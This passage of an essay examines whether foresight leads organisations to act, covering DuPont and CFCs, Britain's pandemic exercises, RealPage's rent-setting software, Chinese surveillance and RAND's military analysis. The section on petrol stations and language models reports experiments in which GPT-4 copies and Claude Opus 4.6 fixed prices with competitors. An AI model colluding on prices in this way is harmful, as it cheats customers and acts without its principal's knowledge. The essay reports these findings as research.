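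By then DuPont also expected regulation. Steed and Kevin Fay, who ran the industry's lobbying group, believed that strict American rules would come unless the industry acted first. The Environmental Protection Agency was already calling for a cut of 85%. An international treaty would be slower and milder, and European competitors would have to obey it too.

The main CFCs had also stopped being very profitable. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few companies had the expertise to make them. Refrigerator makers could afford the increase, because coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost, but they would pay it only if governments restricted CFCs. Like the factory manager's harmless solvent, a substitute was the most profitable choice for DuPont, but only once governments had imposed those restrictions.

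Profit was far from certain, though. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* called DuPont's position a high-risk race, with strong competitors in Japan and elsewhere. Electronics companies, which had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, soon switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes to avoid cleaning the boards. Congress also taxed some of the extra profit producers could make as CFCs became scarce.

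Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that economic interest, alarm over the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation together shaped the treaty. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) warns against giving regulation all the credit, since governments depended on companies to develop the alternatives. This seems right. The evidence became convincing at about the time that regulation looked likely and substitutes looked profitable, so we can't cleanly separate the causes or tell what DuPont would have done with the evidence alone.

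The closest thing to such a test came after 1988, when scientists and campaigners turned their attention to HCFCs, substitutes that damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. DuPont had hoped to meet as much as 40% of future demand with them. It told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could do the job, and argued that even the threat of a ban would discourage investment. It had a reasonable point, because companies that couldn't buy HCFCs might have kept using CFCs. But DuPont was once again defending a product and arguing for more time. In 1991 it accepted limits on the most damaging HCFCs.

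INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school case study, examines why DuPont didn't act in the early 1970s. The most likely reason is that the company had no affordable substitute to sell and no treaty to make customers want one. Only governments could create that market, however much DuPont's scientists improved its forecasts.

### Britain rehearses a pandemic

The British government is a good test of the commenter's doubt that important actors care enough even about pandemics. It had no product to protect, so if foresight leads any organisation to act, it should have led the government to act.

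Exercise Cygnus took place from 18 to 20 October 2016. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report on the exercise, says that more than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the health service, local emergency groups and six prisons. They responded to a scenario set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths, with a vaccine ordered but not yet delivered. Most participants worked from their usual offices by email and telephone, while ministers and officials attended four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee.

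Public Health England found that the command structure was sound, but Britain's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic. Nobody had an overview of all the plans. Some plans mentioned organisations that no longer existed. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff memories of the 2009 swine flu. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care homes and other services could look after them. Participants also made decisions about mass burials, and about which patients hospitals would treat, without considering how the public might react.

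The report listed 22 detailed lessons. The UK Government says in its own account of the exercise that it accepted all 22 recommendations and took forward actions on each, which is a weaker claim than having completed them. For example, Public Health England had suggested reviewing the 2011 national influenza strategy. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, found that this was still Britain's only pandemic strategy when the virus arrived. It was out of date, and the government virtually abandoned it at once.

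The record of what happened after a smaller rehearsal, Exercise Alice, is clearer. The February 2016 exercise simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had contained a real outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including preparing a test that laboratories could scale up, writing a briefing paper on South Korea and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

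The Department of Health was supposed to assign each action to someone, but Hallett found that it never did. Its most senior official admitted to the inquiry that the department had not completed all of them. The unfinished actions included the briefing on South Korea and the planning for quarantine. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had better understood how Asian countries responded.

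These officials knew what needed to be done, since they had written the actions down themselves. Assigning the 12 tasks would have taken almost no resources, and writing a briefing paper not much more. Software that reminded the department every week that nobody was responsible for quarantine planning might well have helped, even without reasoning very well, because someone had already worked out what to do.

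But Britain's foresight was also worse than Exxon's. Hallett concludes that the government prepared for the wrong pandemic by planning mainly for influenza. In 2017 and 2018 the World Health Organization listed SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, among the diseases most in need of research, and in 2018 it added "Disease X" for an illness nobody had yet seen. British ministers didn't hear a wide enough range of scientific opinion and didn't do enough to question the advice they got. Their advisers lacked the freedom to disagree and often fell into groupthink. A good reasoning tool might have helped with these failings by prompting them to consider what would happen if the next virus wasn't influenza.

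The government did act on some warnings. In 2015 it tested how four specialist hospital centres would handle Ebola and found that they would struggle with several patients at once. It then set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases that included four new centres for airborne diseases, with eight beds in total. Hallett considers this a notable success, but only for small outbreaks. Eight beds cost little, whereas preparing for the pandemic simulated in Cygnus would have required spare capacity in hospitals and care services that were already close to their limits.

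South Korea and Taiwan had both already suffered coronavirus outbreaks, and they prepared better than Britain for another. After its MERS outbreak, South Korea built up hospital capacity and a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan drew on its experience of SARS. Britain had only one confirmed SARS infection in the epidemic of 2002 to 2003, and swine flu turned out to be mild, which Hallett says gave its governments a false sense of security. A three-day exercise simulating hundreds of thousands of deaths had less effect on a government than a real outbreak. A forecast from a reasoning tool, however accurate, would be more like the exercise than the outbreak.

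Hallett concluded that all four British governments had failed their citizens in their planning and policy, and that better preparation might have prevented some of the human and financial losses. She accepted that only politicians can decide how much to spend on an event that may never happen, and that they will be tempted to put more immediate problems first. But she called the spending vital because failing to prepare costs far more. The commenter's doubt was largely justified, though part of Britain's problem was that it had predicted the wrong disease.

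### What made the difference

The organisations differed in what they stood to lose and in who could put pressure on them:

| | Exxon | DuPont | British government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | Sales of its main product | A product that made up about 2% of sales and earned little | Money and staff needed for other public services |
| Insiders who knew | Scientists, planners and senior managers | Scientists, the head of the CFC business and senior managers | Ministers, officials and health agencies |
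| Outsiders with influence | Governments, investors and courts | American regulators, Congress and large customers | Parliament and voters, if they knew |

The cost of acting explains much of the difference between DuPont's response and Exxon's. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain much the same company, while Exxon could not have stopped selling oil and gas without becoming a different one. In 1997 Maxwell and Briscoe warned that the success of the Montreal Protocol would be hard to repeat with climate change, because the costs of preventing it would fall heavily on a few industries while the benefits would be spread thinly. They advised regulators to look for companies that would gain from a rule and to form coalitions of "the green and the greedy". A reasoning tool might help regulators find such companies, but it could equally help the companies that would lose from a rule to organise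 against it first.

Cost doesn't explain everything, since the British government failed to do even cheap things. In all three organisations the warning reached people with the power to act on it. At DuPont, Steed and McFarland could take their advice straight to the head of the CFC business, who had to decide whether to go on making one product. A pandemic, however, involved more than a dozen government departments, four governments and many local bodies, and Hallett described the institutions responsible as "labyrinthine". When responsibility is shared that widely, everyone involved can foresee the harm and still expect somebody else to deal with it.

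DuPont also faced outsiders who could hurt it quickly. Shoppers could buy a different deodorant, Johnson Wax could change its formula and Congress could pass a law. Exxon faced governments and courts too, but it worked to persuade the public that neither had good reason to act, and the lawsuits over what it knew came decades after its forecasts.

Hardly anyone outside the British government knew what Cygnus had found. BreakingNews.ie (2020) describes the report as a secret document that was leaked to the *Guardian* and became public in May 2020, during the pandemic. Care home managers might have asked awkward questions in 2017 if they had known that officials doubted whether social care could take in hospital patients.

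To close this gap, the inquiry recommended that governments publish the findings of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*). In a June 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) marked another recommendation, on regular preparedness reports, as closed, but not this one. Under the proposed rule, the Cygnus findings would have been public by January 2017, about three years before Covid-19 reached Britain. Opposition politicians and care homes could then have asked each year what the government had done about them, although few voters would probably have demanded more spending on a disease that might never come.

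## Rent-setting software and state surveillance

Exxon and DuPont employed their own scientists to predict the effects of their products, but a landlord in the United States can subscribe to software that predicts tenants' behaviour and recommends a rent. The largest supplier is RealPage, a company in Texas. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimate that landlords use its programs for about 4.2 million flats. Landlords seem to find the programs useful, since RealPage's customers renewed at an average rate of 96.5% in 2019. The tenants who pay the recommended rents don't choose the software.

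### From leases to a recommended rent

RealPage sold three programs. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management, worked in similar ways. The third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought from a competitor in 2017, relies on data that landlords enter themselves. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement of its lawsuit against RealPage, describes most of the steps the first two programs took to produce a rent.

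1. They collected records from the software that landlords use to run their buildings. These included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, tenants' answers and expected occupancy. Competitors can see an advertised rent, but they can't normally see what a tenant agreed to pay.
2. RealPage used records from many landlords to train its models. In AI Revenue Management, one model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat in a particular building. Two others predict how likely a current tenant is to renew.
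3. The program combined these predictions with other information to estimate supply and demand in one building. It also estimated how strongly demand would respond to a change in rent, using anonymised rents from a variety of sources. If a building had less than two years of records, the program could borrow another building's.
4. RealPage and landlords telephoned and emailed competing buildings to ask about their rents. The program used the answers to work out where each type of flat stood in the local market.
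5. The program recommended a rent for each type of flat and priced the individual flats. Special rules called guardrails could override the models. The Justice Department says these tended to push rents above the competitive level.
6. The manager's screen offered a choice between accepting the rents and reviewing them. Managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of recommendations.

RealPage says that landlords may follow, change or ignore its advice. But *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, summarises the Justice Department's allegation that RealPage pressed landlords to accept recommendations automatically and required anyone who rejected one to give a business reason, separately for each type of flat.

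A landlord could complete all six steps without speaking to a rival. He asked for a good result and didn't have to know how the program reached it, like the participants in the die experiment who turned a dial towards profit.

### Better timing or less competition

Calder-Wang and Kim distinguish two ways such a program could increase a landlord's profit. It could help him react faster when demand changes, so he cuts rents sooner in a recession and raises them sooner in a boom. It could also recommend the rents that would earn the most for all its users together, as if they were one company.

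The second way works because tenants can move. In the ten cities that Calder-Wang and Kim studied most closely, a typical large building that raises its rents by 1% loses about 3.3% of its demand. If all the large buildings in their data raise rents by 1% together, they lose only about 1.3%, because their tenants have fewer places to move to. An increase that would reduce one landlord's profit if made alone can raise profits when a group makes it together. Outsiders don't know whether RealPage's programs calculated the best rent using the demand lost when one building raises rents or when many do.

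To find out what happened in practice, Calder-Wang and Kim compiled yearly rents and occupancy for large apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By the end, their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million flats. They used old conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used the software and when each had started. By 2019, the software's users included the 20 largest management companies and managed a quarter of the buildings.

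They then compared users' buildings with others of similar quality in the same area:

| Year | Difference in rent | Difference in occupancy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −3.8% | +0.4 |
| 2012 | +0.7% | −0.5 |
| 2015 | +2.7% | −0.7 |
| 2018 | +2.0% | −0.5 |

The occupancy figure for 2009 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the lower rents that year are good evidence of better timing. Coordinating landlords would have charged more in the recession. The higher rents after 2012 are harder to interpret, because faster reactions and coordination would both raise rents in a boom.

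Calder-Wang and Kim found that for each additional 10 percentage points of YieldStar use among nearby buildings, a YieldStar user's rents were about 0.4% higher and its occupancy about 0.4 percentage points lower. Coordination should move rents and occupancy in opposite directions like this as more neighbours adopt the software, whereas better timing should move them in the same direction. However, differences in the buildings' costs could produce the same pattern as coordination.

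Their main test tries to rule that out. It assumes that each landlord maximises

own profit + *τ* × profits of other landlords with the same software

If *τ* is 0, a landlord competes with other landlords, and if it is 1, he values their profits as much as his own. *τ* resembles the factory manager's *w*, but applies to competitors instead of neighbours. A landlord can behave as if his *τ* were high without caring about his competitors, because the program may weigh their profits for him.

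For different values of *τ*, Calder-Wang and Kim calculated the markup over cost that a landlord would charge. They subtracted this markup from the actual rent and treated the remainder as the building's cost. If *τ* is right, the unexplained part of these costs shouldn't depend on things that affect only competition, such as how closely nearby buildings resemble this one.

From 2009 to 2017, joint profit-seeking explained rents significantly better than competition, both among YieldStar users and among LRO users. The test showed no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. After RealPage bought LRO, the test did not clearly distinguish full coordination from competition in the combined group, which fits other evidence that the two programs continued to run separately.

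The result for LRO doesn't fit easily with the simplest explanation, that landlords coordinated rents by pooling confidential data. Even the Justice Department acknowledges that LRO didn't need the same type and quantity of confidential data as YieldStar, yet its users' rents also looked coordinated. Calder-Wang and Kim can't say why, because they had no access to the programs. Someone might have written the code to raise landlords' joint profits. But a program could also overcharge by mistake, for example if it underestimates how many tenants will leave when rents rise. Landlords whose programs make the same mistake will all charge more, and the mistake may persist because they all earn more from it.

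### How much tenants paid

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average user's rent in 2019. The Council of Economic Advisers arrived at a much higher figure:

| | Calder-Wang and Kim | Council of Economic Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2023 |
| Extra rent per flat each month | $25 | $70 |
| Share of rent | About 1.4% | 4% |
| Total per year | About $1.3 billion | $3.8 billion |
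| Was there coordination? | Tested | Assumed |

The first total is $25 a month for each of 4.2 million flats over twelve months. Calder-Wang and Kim give $1.5 billion in their paper, which doesn't follow from their monthly figure of about $105 million.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) uses figures from a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper to measure how readily tenants move, so the council's estimate isn't independent evidence. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised those figures considerably. The council also had data on rents and software use only for whole metropolitan areas. The $25 estimate is therefore the better guide, though it could be too low. Both estimates leave out landlords without the software, who can charge more when those with it do. Calder-Wang and Kim also calculate that the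 figure would have been $53 if RealPage had fully coordinated its two groups of customers.

Some economists doubt that landlords had much to gain from coordination. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, writing for the business news publisher PYMNTS, point out that apartment buildings are usually nearly full. If one landlord raises his rents, his rivals have few empty apartments for the tenants who leave, so competition from them wasn't holding his rents down much to begin with. They think this explains why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month is small. Their argument concerns the size of the harm, and that amount still cost a household $300 a year for nothing in return.

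Rents may instead have risen because landlords knew more, without any coordination. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that shared information can change prices even when each company acts only in its own interest. They propose a way to separate the two effects, but their preliminary draft contains no results.

### The case for the software

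RealPage denies wrongdoing. The National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025) quotes RealPage's lawyer as saying that the confidential rents in its data were typically lower than advertised ones, and that using them had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. A program that copied other landlords' prices would recommend lower rents if it used real rents instead of advertised ones, but RealPage says its software relies mostly on supply and demand within each building.

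The recession of 2008 to 2010 supports part of this defence. Many landlords were slow to notice that demand had fallen and kept asking for rents that left flats empty. Users of the software cut rents sooner, which they did for profit but which also benefited tenants.

In a boom, the same quick reactions cost tenants money. Economists may call this efficient, because flats go to the people who will pay most for them rather than to whoever finds an underpriced one, but tenants are unlikely to see it as a benefit. From 2012 onwards, users' buildings had higher rents and more empty flats than similar buildings, the opposite of what RealPage's lawyer described. However, this comparison covers everything the software did, so it can't isolate the effect of the confidential data.

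Far more tenants experienced the increases than the cuts. In Calder-Wang and Kim's data, landlords used pricing software for about 570,000 flats in 2009 and 2.3 million in 2018. This is partly because the software spread during a long recovery, and another recession might bring cuts to more tenants. The effect of coordination, however, grows as more landlords join. In Seattle in 2009, few landlords used the software, so coordination added little and better timing lowered users' rents overall. By 2019, both effects were raising rents.

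This matters more to the argument about reasoning tools than the exact dollar amount. Vaintrob's model scores each institution separately, as if the good or harm its decisions do didn't depend on what the others did. Here the harm comes from many landlords using the same tool. A landlord who was the only user in his city could profit from better timing and hurt hardly anyone.

### The lawsuits

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that landlords had agreed to share confidential information through the software and to use it to align their rents. They also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategies, and that its store of data helped it monopolise the market for such software. According to the complaint, RealPage and the landlords knew the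 software's purpose and explained it with the phrase "a rising tide rises all ships".

RealPage and the department announced a settlement in November 2025. Its main terms deal with data:

- When recommending a rent, the software may not use competing landlords' confidential data, apart from narrow exceptions such as some old survey results.
- RealPage may train models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a current lease.
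- Its existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on confidential data may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
- RealPage must not make it hard to reject a recommendation, and any limit on rent cuts must match the limit on increases.
- It must end its surveys of competitors, and stop discussing pricing strategies at meetings about the software.
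- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

The settlement contains no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing (Baker McKenzie, *United States DOJ settles RealPage case*, 2025). The department's head of antitrust defended it as equal to any relief the government would have got (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing*, 2025). A critic said the settlement would encourage companies throughout the economy to fix prices with algorithms (Common Dreams, *'Terrible for Renters'*, 2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

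These terms should make it harder for landlords to see each other's confidential data. But if Calder-Wang and Kim are right about LRO, landlords may be able to coordinate with much less of that data than YieldStar used. The rules on rejecting recommendations and on rent cuts may then matter more than the rules on data, because those rules let a landlord who wants more tenants undercut the others.

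Tenants began bringing their own cases in 2022. In October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, from the Swedish business site Realtid, adds that 41 landlords and managers will pay the money but deny breaking the law, and that the case against RealPage itself continues. Strupp describes the whole case as settled, but the order she quotes dismisses only the claims against defendants who settled. North Carolina's own case was still active after the judge approved the federal settlement, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

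The $360 million equals about three and a half months of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate for all users in 2019. The 41 defendants are only some of those users, so they may have given up a larger share of their own gains. Still, a landlord who expected a payment of this size might well have decided the software was worth it. A modest penalty works better when a less harmful choice is almost as profitable, as in the solvent example.

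The Tennessee court had already declined to treat the landlords' conduct as ordinary price-fixing, which American courts condemn automatically. It applied the more lenient "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against possible benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons: landlords had joined at different times, hadn't communicated directly, hadn't let the program make all their decisions and had no way to punish anyone who left, and the technology was new. Most of these also make software convenient for companies that want to coordinate. A traditional cartel needs meetings and threats because its members are tempted to cheat, and the meetings often expose it.

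### Petrol stations and language models

Calder-Wang and Kim know of only one earlier study of whether pricing algorithms reduce competition in a real market. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody published a list of stations that used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed prices and how fast it reacted to rivals.

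Stations with competitors nearby earned higher margins after adopting the software, but isolated stations did not. Where two or three stations shared a local market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. If the software had helped only by predicting demand, the isolated stations should have gained as well. This suggests that the extra profit came from weaker competition, which is also the most likely explanation for part of the rise in RealPage users' rents.

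Both kinds of software are built for one job, but general language models may make such specialised tools unnecessary. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products in a simulated market. In each round, each copy received past prices and its own profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The copies soon settled on prices above the competitive level.

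Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were higher when the instructions warned against anything that would undermine profitability, and lower when they pointed out that a cheaper product usually sells more. Both sound like ordinary business advice. Fish and colleagues examined the models' written plans and found that concerns expressed there about starting a price war helped keep prices up.

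Models newer than GPT-4 don't seem more reluctant to fix prices. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run simulated businesses, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had arranged prices with its competitors in a contest between AI-run vending machines. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which strongly encourages such behaviour. A real shopkeeper would probably use milder wording, but the GPT-4 experiment suggests that mild wording can be enough.

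A shopkeeper who asks an AI agent to set his prices may cheat his customers without meaning to or knowing it. He would learn about it only if the agent told him, and his accounts would just show a good month. This counts against the hopeful view that a reasoning tool would improve careless users' decisions.

### Surveillance in China

Governments can also use better information against people who have no say in how it is collected. Facial recognition identifies people and doesn't compare plans, so it isn't a reasoning-assistance tool. But it gives officials information they used to plan without, and researchers have measured some of the effects. A later section covers state officials who use chatbots.

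Some people expect better information to make an authoritarian government less brutal, because a ruler who can't tell his opponents from everyone else may punish a whole village to reach a few rebels. The political scientist Xu Xu (2021) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that ignorance can also make a ruler more generous, because if anyone might be an opponent, he has to keep everyone reasonably content.

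Suppose, with invented figures, that a district has 1,000 people, 20 of whom would organise a revolt. Officials don't know which 20, so they spend 1,000 on services, 1 per resident, and the revolt never attracts enough support. Then they buy a surveillance system for 300 that identifies the 20, and imprison them at a cost of 10 each. Surveillance and imprisonment together cost 500, so officials can save up to 500 overall by cutting services. The 20 lose their freedom, and the other 980 get worse schools and clinics although they did nothing to attract attention.

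If the officials would otherwise have punished a village of 100 to reach the 20, the system would have spared the other 80. The system's effect depends on what the officials would have done without it.

Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu tested his theory by comparing how counties changed after they got a system with how others changed over the same period. Counties with surveillance spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods. This fits his prediction that officials replace broad benefits with targeted repression, and he concludes that better-informed dictatorships leave their citizens worse off.

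Xu's method assumes that the counties would have followed similar paths without the surveillance. If officials installed it where they already expected trouble, some of the extra arrests might have happened anyway. The number of arrested activists also doesn't show how many bystanders the police left alone because they knew whom they were looking for. So some people may have benefited as the optimists expect. But the fall in public goods affected everyone in the county, and the argument that surveillance makes punishment less indiscriminate doesn't account for it.

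*AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), examines whether such systems work for the governments that buy them. Beraja and colleagues combined records of local unrest in China with government contracts for facial recognition, and found that local authorities bought more of it after unrest. They then tested whether it prevented later protests. Because a quiet year might have other causes, they used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that would normally bring people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition.

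By the standard of decision quality, the local authorities had bought a good tool. Preventing unrest can protect people from riots. But protest is one of the few ways Chinese citizens can hold officials accountable for a harmful decision, and the authorities were buying a way to avoid that accountability.

The purchases also improved the technology. Beraja and colleagues found that companies with these contracts later developed more new software, for both commercial customers and the government, and became more likely to export. The researchers found no sign that other AI companies suffered. A government that wants to control its population can therefore help fund the tools that less repressive customers use and those that other repressive governments import.

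## RAND's advice to the United States military

In 1946, the American air force funded a research project at the aircraft maker Douglas. The project soon became an independent non-profit, the RAND Corporation. RAND's economists, mathematicians and engineers did by hand, for officers, roughly what a reasoning-assistance tool should do. Much of their work is now public, so we can check how a powerful military used it.

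In an anniversary history, RAND (1996) explains that its founders wanted access to the Air Force at every level and as much freedom as possible to choose their own research goals. This freedom mattered because some of RAND's most useful work began when its staff decided that the Air Force had asked the wrong question.

### Systems analysis

RAND's best-known method was systems analysis. An analyst defines the objective, lists ways of reaching it, estimates what each would cost and achieve, and changes the assumptions to see whether the same option is still best. Schlesinger (1967), in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, described it as rigorous and, with luck, quantitative thinking about the gains from a course of action and the resources it uses.

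The mathematics in systems analysis is usually simple. Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019) quotes the writer Clark Murdock as saying that systems analysts don't usually try to compute the best possible solution. They put more effort into exploring different assumptions than into working out one set in detail. Alain Enthoven, who went from RAND to the Pentagon, said that people learn the necessary economics in their second year at university but don't believe it until after their doctorate.

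RAND knew that officers could misuse analysis. In *Analysis for military decisions*, a reissue of lectures RAND gave in the 1950s, Quade (2000) set out to show decision-makers the weaknesses and possible abuses of analysis rather than teach them to do it themselves. One lecture used RAND's study of air bases as a case history.

### Where to keep the bombers

In the early 1950s the United States planned to fight a nuclear war largely with bombers flying from overseas bases near the Soviet Union. The Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters, asked RAND about these bases, and RAND started work in the summer of 1951. By the usual account, the Air Staff wanted to know how to build and supply the bases at the lowest cost. According to RAND, General Vandenberg, who headed the Air Force, asked for faster progress in 1952, and the analysts finished the first phase in 1953. The full report, *Selection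 and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), came out a year later.

There was a good argument for overseas bases. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, noted that bombers based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same bombers based in the United States. But a base close to the enemy is also easier to attack. Suppose, with otherwise invented figures, that the Air Force has 100 bombers and that each can fly one strike from home or 2.5 from overseas. The Soviet Union attacks first, and its attack can reach only the overseas bases:

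| Bombers destroyed overseas before take-off | Strikes from overseas | Strikes from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 50 | 100 |

The overseas bases are better only if fewer than 60 bombers are lost on the ground. Wohlstetter and Rowen added that the ability to fly again quickly from them has little value if the first wave of bombers decides the war.

Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore considered which arrangement would leave enough bombers to strike back after a Soviet attack. They measured how far each base was from its targets, from good places to enter Soviet airspace, from its supplies and from the points where the Soviets could launch an attack on it. They estimated how these distances together affected costs, losses to enemy fighters and losses on the ground.

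Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refuelling, so that the bombers would spend little time where they could easily be attacked. The Air Force's leaders are generally said to have accepted the main idea in late 1953. But the Air Force also came to rely heavily on refuelling in the air, which Wohlstetter and colleagues had considered more expensive, so RAND's advice only partly explains where the bombers ended up.

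Wohlstetter wanted to keep the overseas bases. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, he called them "indispensable" and explained that he had examined only one of their uses at length. He also kept testing his own advice. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be useless against ballistic missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning.

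This work probably made nuclear war less likely. A commander who expects to lose his bombers if he waits has a reason to launch them at the first alarm, even a false one. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling, who had worked at RAND, made this argument for forces that can survive an attack. But if deterrence had failed and war had broken out anyway, more surviving bombers would have killed more people in the Soviet Union.

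### Locks on nuclear weapons

*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, another RAND study, by Iklé and two colleagues (1958), proposed putting locks on nuclear weapons and making wider use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing outside the conditions of a real attack. For example, a missile warhead might first have to undergo the acceleration of a launch, which a fall from a lorry would not produce. Such sensors guard mainly against accidents, while a lock can also stop someone who has decided to set off a weapon without permission.

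Iklé later recalled that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon (Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*). That date is a year before his memorandum, which is one reason not to give RAND all the credit for the locks.

The locks that became standard, called permissive action links, open only with a code. In 1960, members of Congress touring bases in Europe were alarmed by how lightly the allies guarded American weapons there. Government laboratories developed a suitable lock, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. Some officers disliked the idea because a jammed lock could make a weapon useless in a war.

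The online archive that published Iklé's memorandum calls it a key document in the history of nuclear safety, but also part of a broader discussion. Others had studied the danger before him. The Federation of American Scientists' *acceptable nuclear risks* mentions a 1955 Army report on how much risk of accidental detonation was acceptable, and a 1957 report by Sandia, a weapons laboratory, that built on it. The National Security Archive, which obtains and publishes secret government records, has released a Sandia history that describes years of engineering work on the problem.

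RAND seems to have been among the first to argue thoroughly for locks, and its argument reached the people who handled the weapons. But without the engineers, Congress and Kennedy, that argument might not have led to any locks. The evidence doesn't show whether locks would have come later, or at all, without Iklé.

### Two readings of the Vietnam interviews

In April 1964 the Pentagon asked RAND to find out why the Viet Cong, the communist-led rebels in South Vietnam, were fighting. The political scientists John Donnell and Joseph Zasloff did most of the work with a team of Vietnamese interviewers. *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* (Donnell, Pauker and Zasloff, 1965) drew on interviews with 145 prisoners, defectors and suspects.

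The older fighters believed they were continuing their struggle for independence from France. Many younger ones had joined because of injustice in their villages, poor prospects or fear of conscription into the government's army. The Viet Cong also kidnapped recruits, but usually combined force with persuasion. The fighters' living conditions were miserable, yet morale seemed to be rising. Most defectors had left because they were exhausted or missed their families, and many still admired the cause.

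*Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010) discusses what happened next. It is a set of reviews by historians of the history of RAND's work on the war by Elliott, a former RAND interviewer. In December 1964 Donnell and Zasloff told General William Westmoreland, the American commander, that the Viet Cong amounted to an alternative government. Westmoreland listened carefully and asked whether they believed in God. His senior staff insisted that the findings had to be wrong, since the Americans were offering the peasants roads, electricity and running water.

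In Washington, the two researchers briefed John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defence whose office had sponsored the study. Afterwards his deputy, Harry Rowen, who had also worked on the air-base study, told McNaughton that they seemed to have joined the side that was going to lose. McNaughton agreed, but he had already concluded that the United States should fight hard even if it failed, because its willingness to fight would impress its allies. RAND issued the written report in March 1965, the month the first American ground troops landed.

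Some people at RAND decided that its research had to be more "actionable". Guy Pauker, the report's third author, suggested using the interviews to find out what the Viet Cong feared. Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union, had skimmed the material and decided that the Viet Cong feared American air power most. RAND's budget for Vietnam soon rose from $100,000 to $1 million, and much of the new money came from the Air Force.

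Gouré took over the project. *Some Findings of the Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Study* (Gouré, Russo and Scott, 1966) summarised about 450 interviews from 1965. Fighters described constant movement, lost sleep and fear of aircraft. Gouré and colleagues reported that air and artillery attacks had not caused widespread hatred of the Americans, and that villagers who got a warning tended to blame the Viet Cong for drawing the attack. The report's first recommendation was to make even greater use of air surveillance and attacks by day and night.

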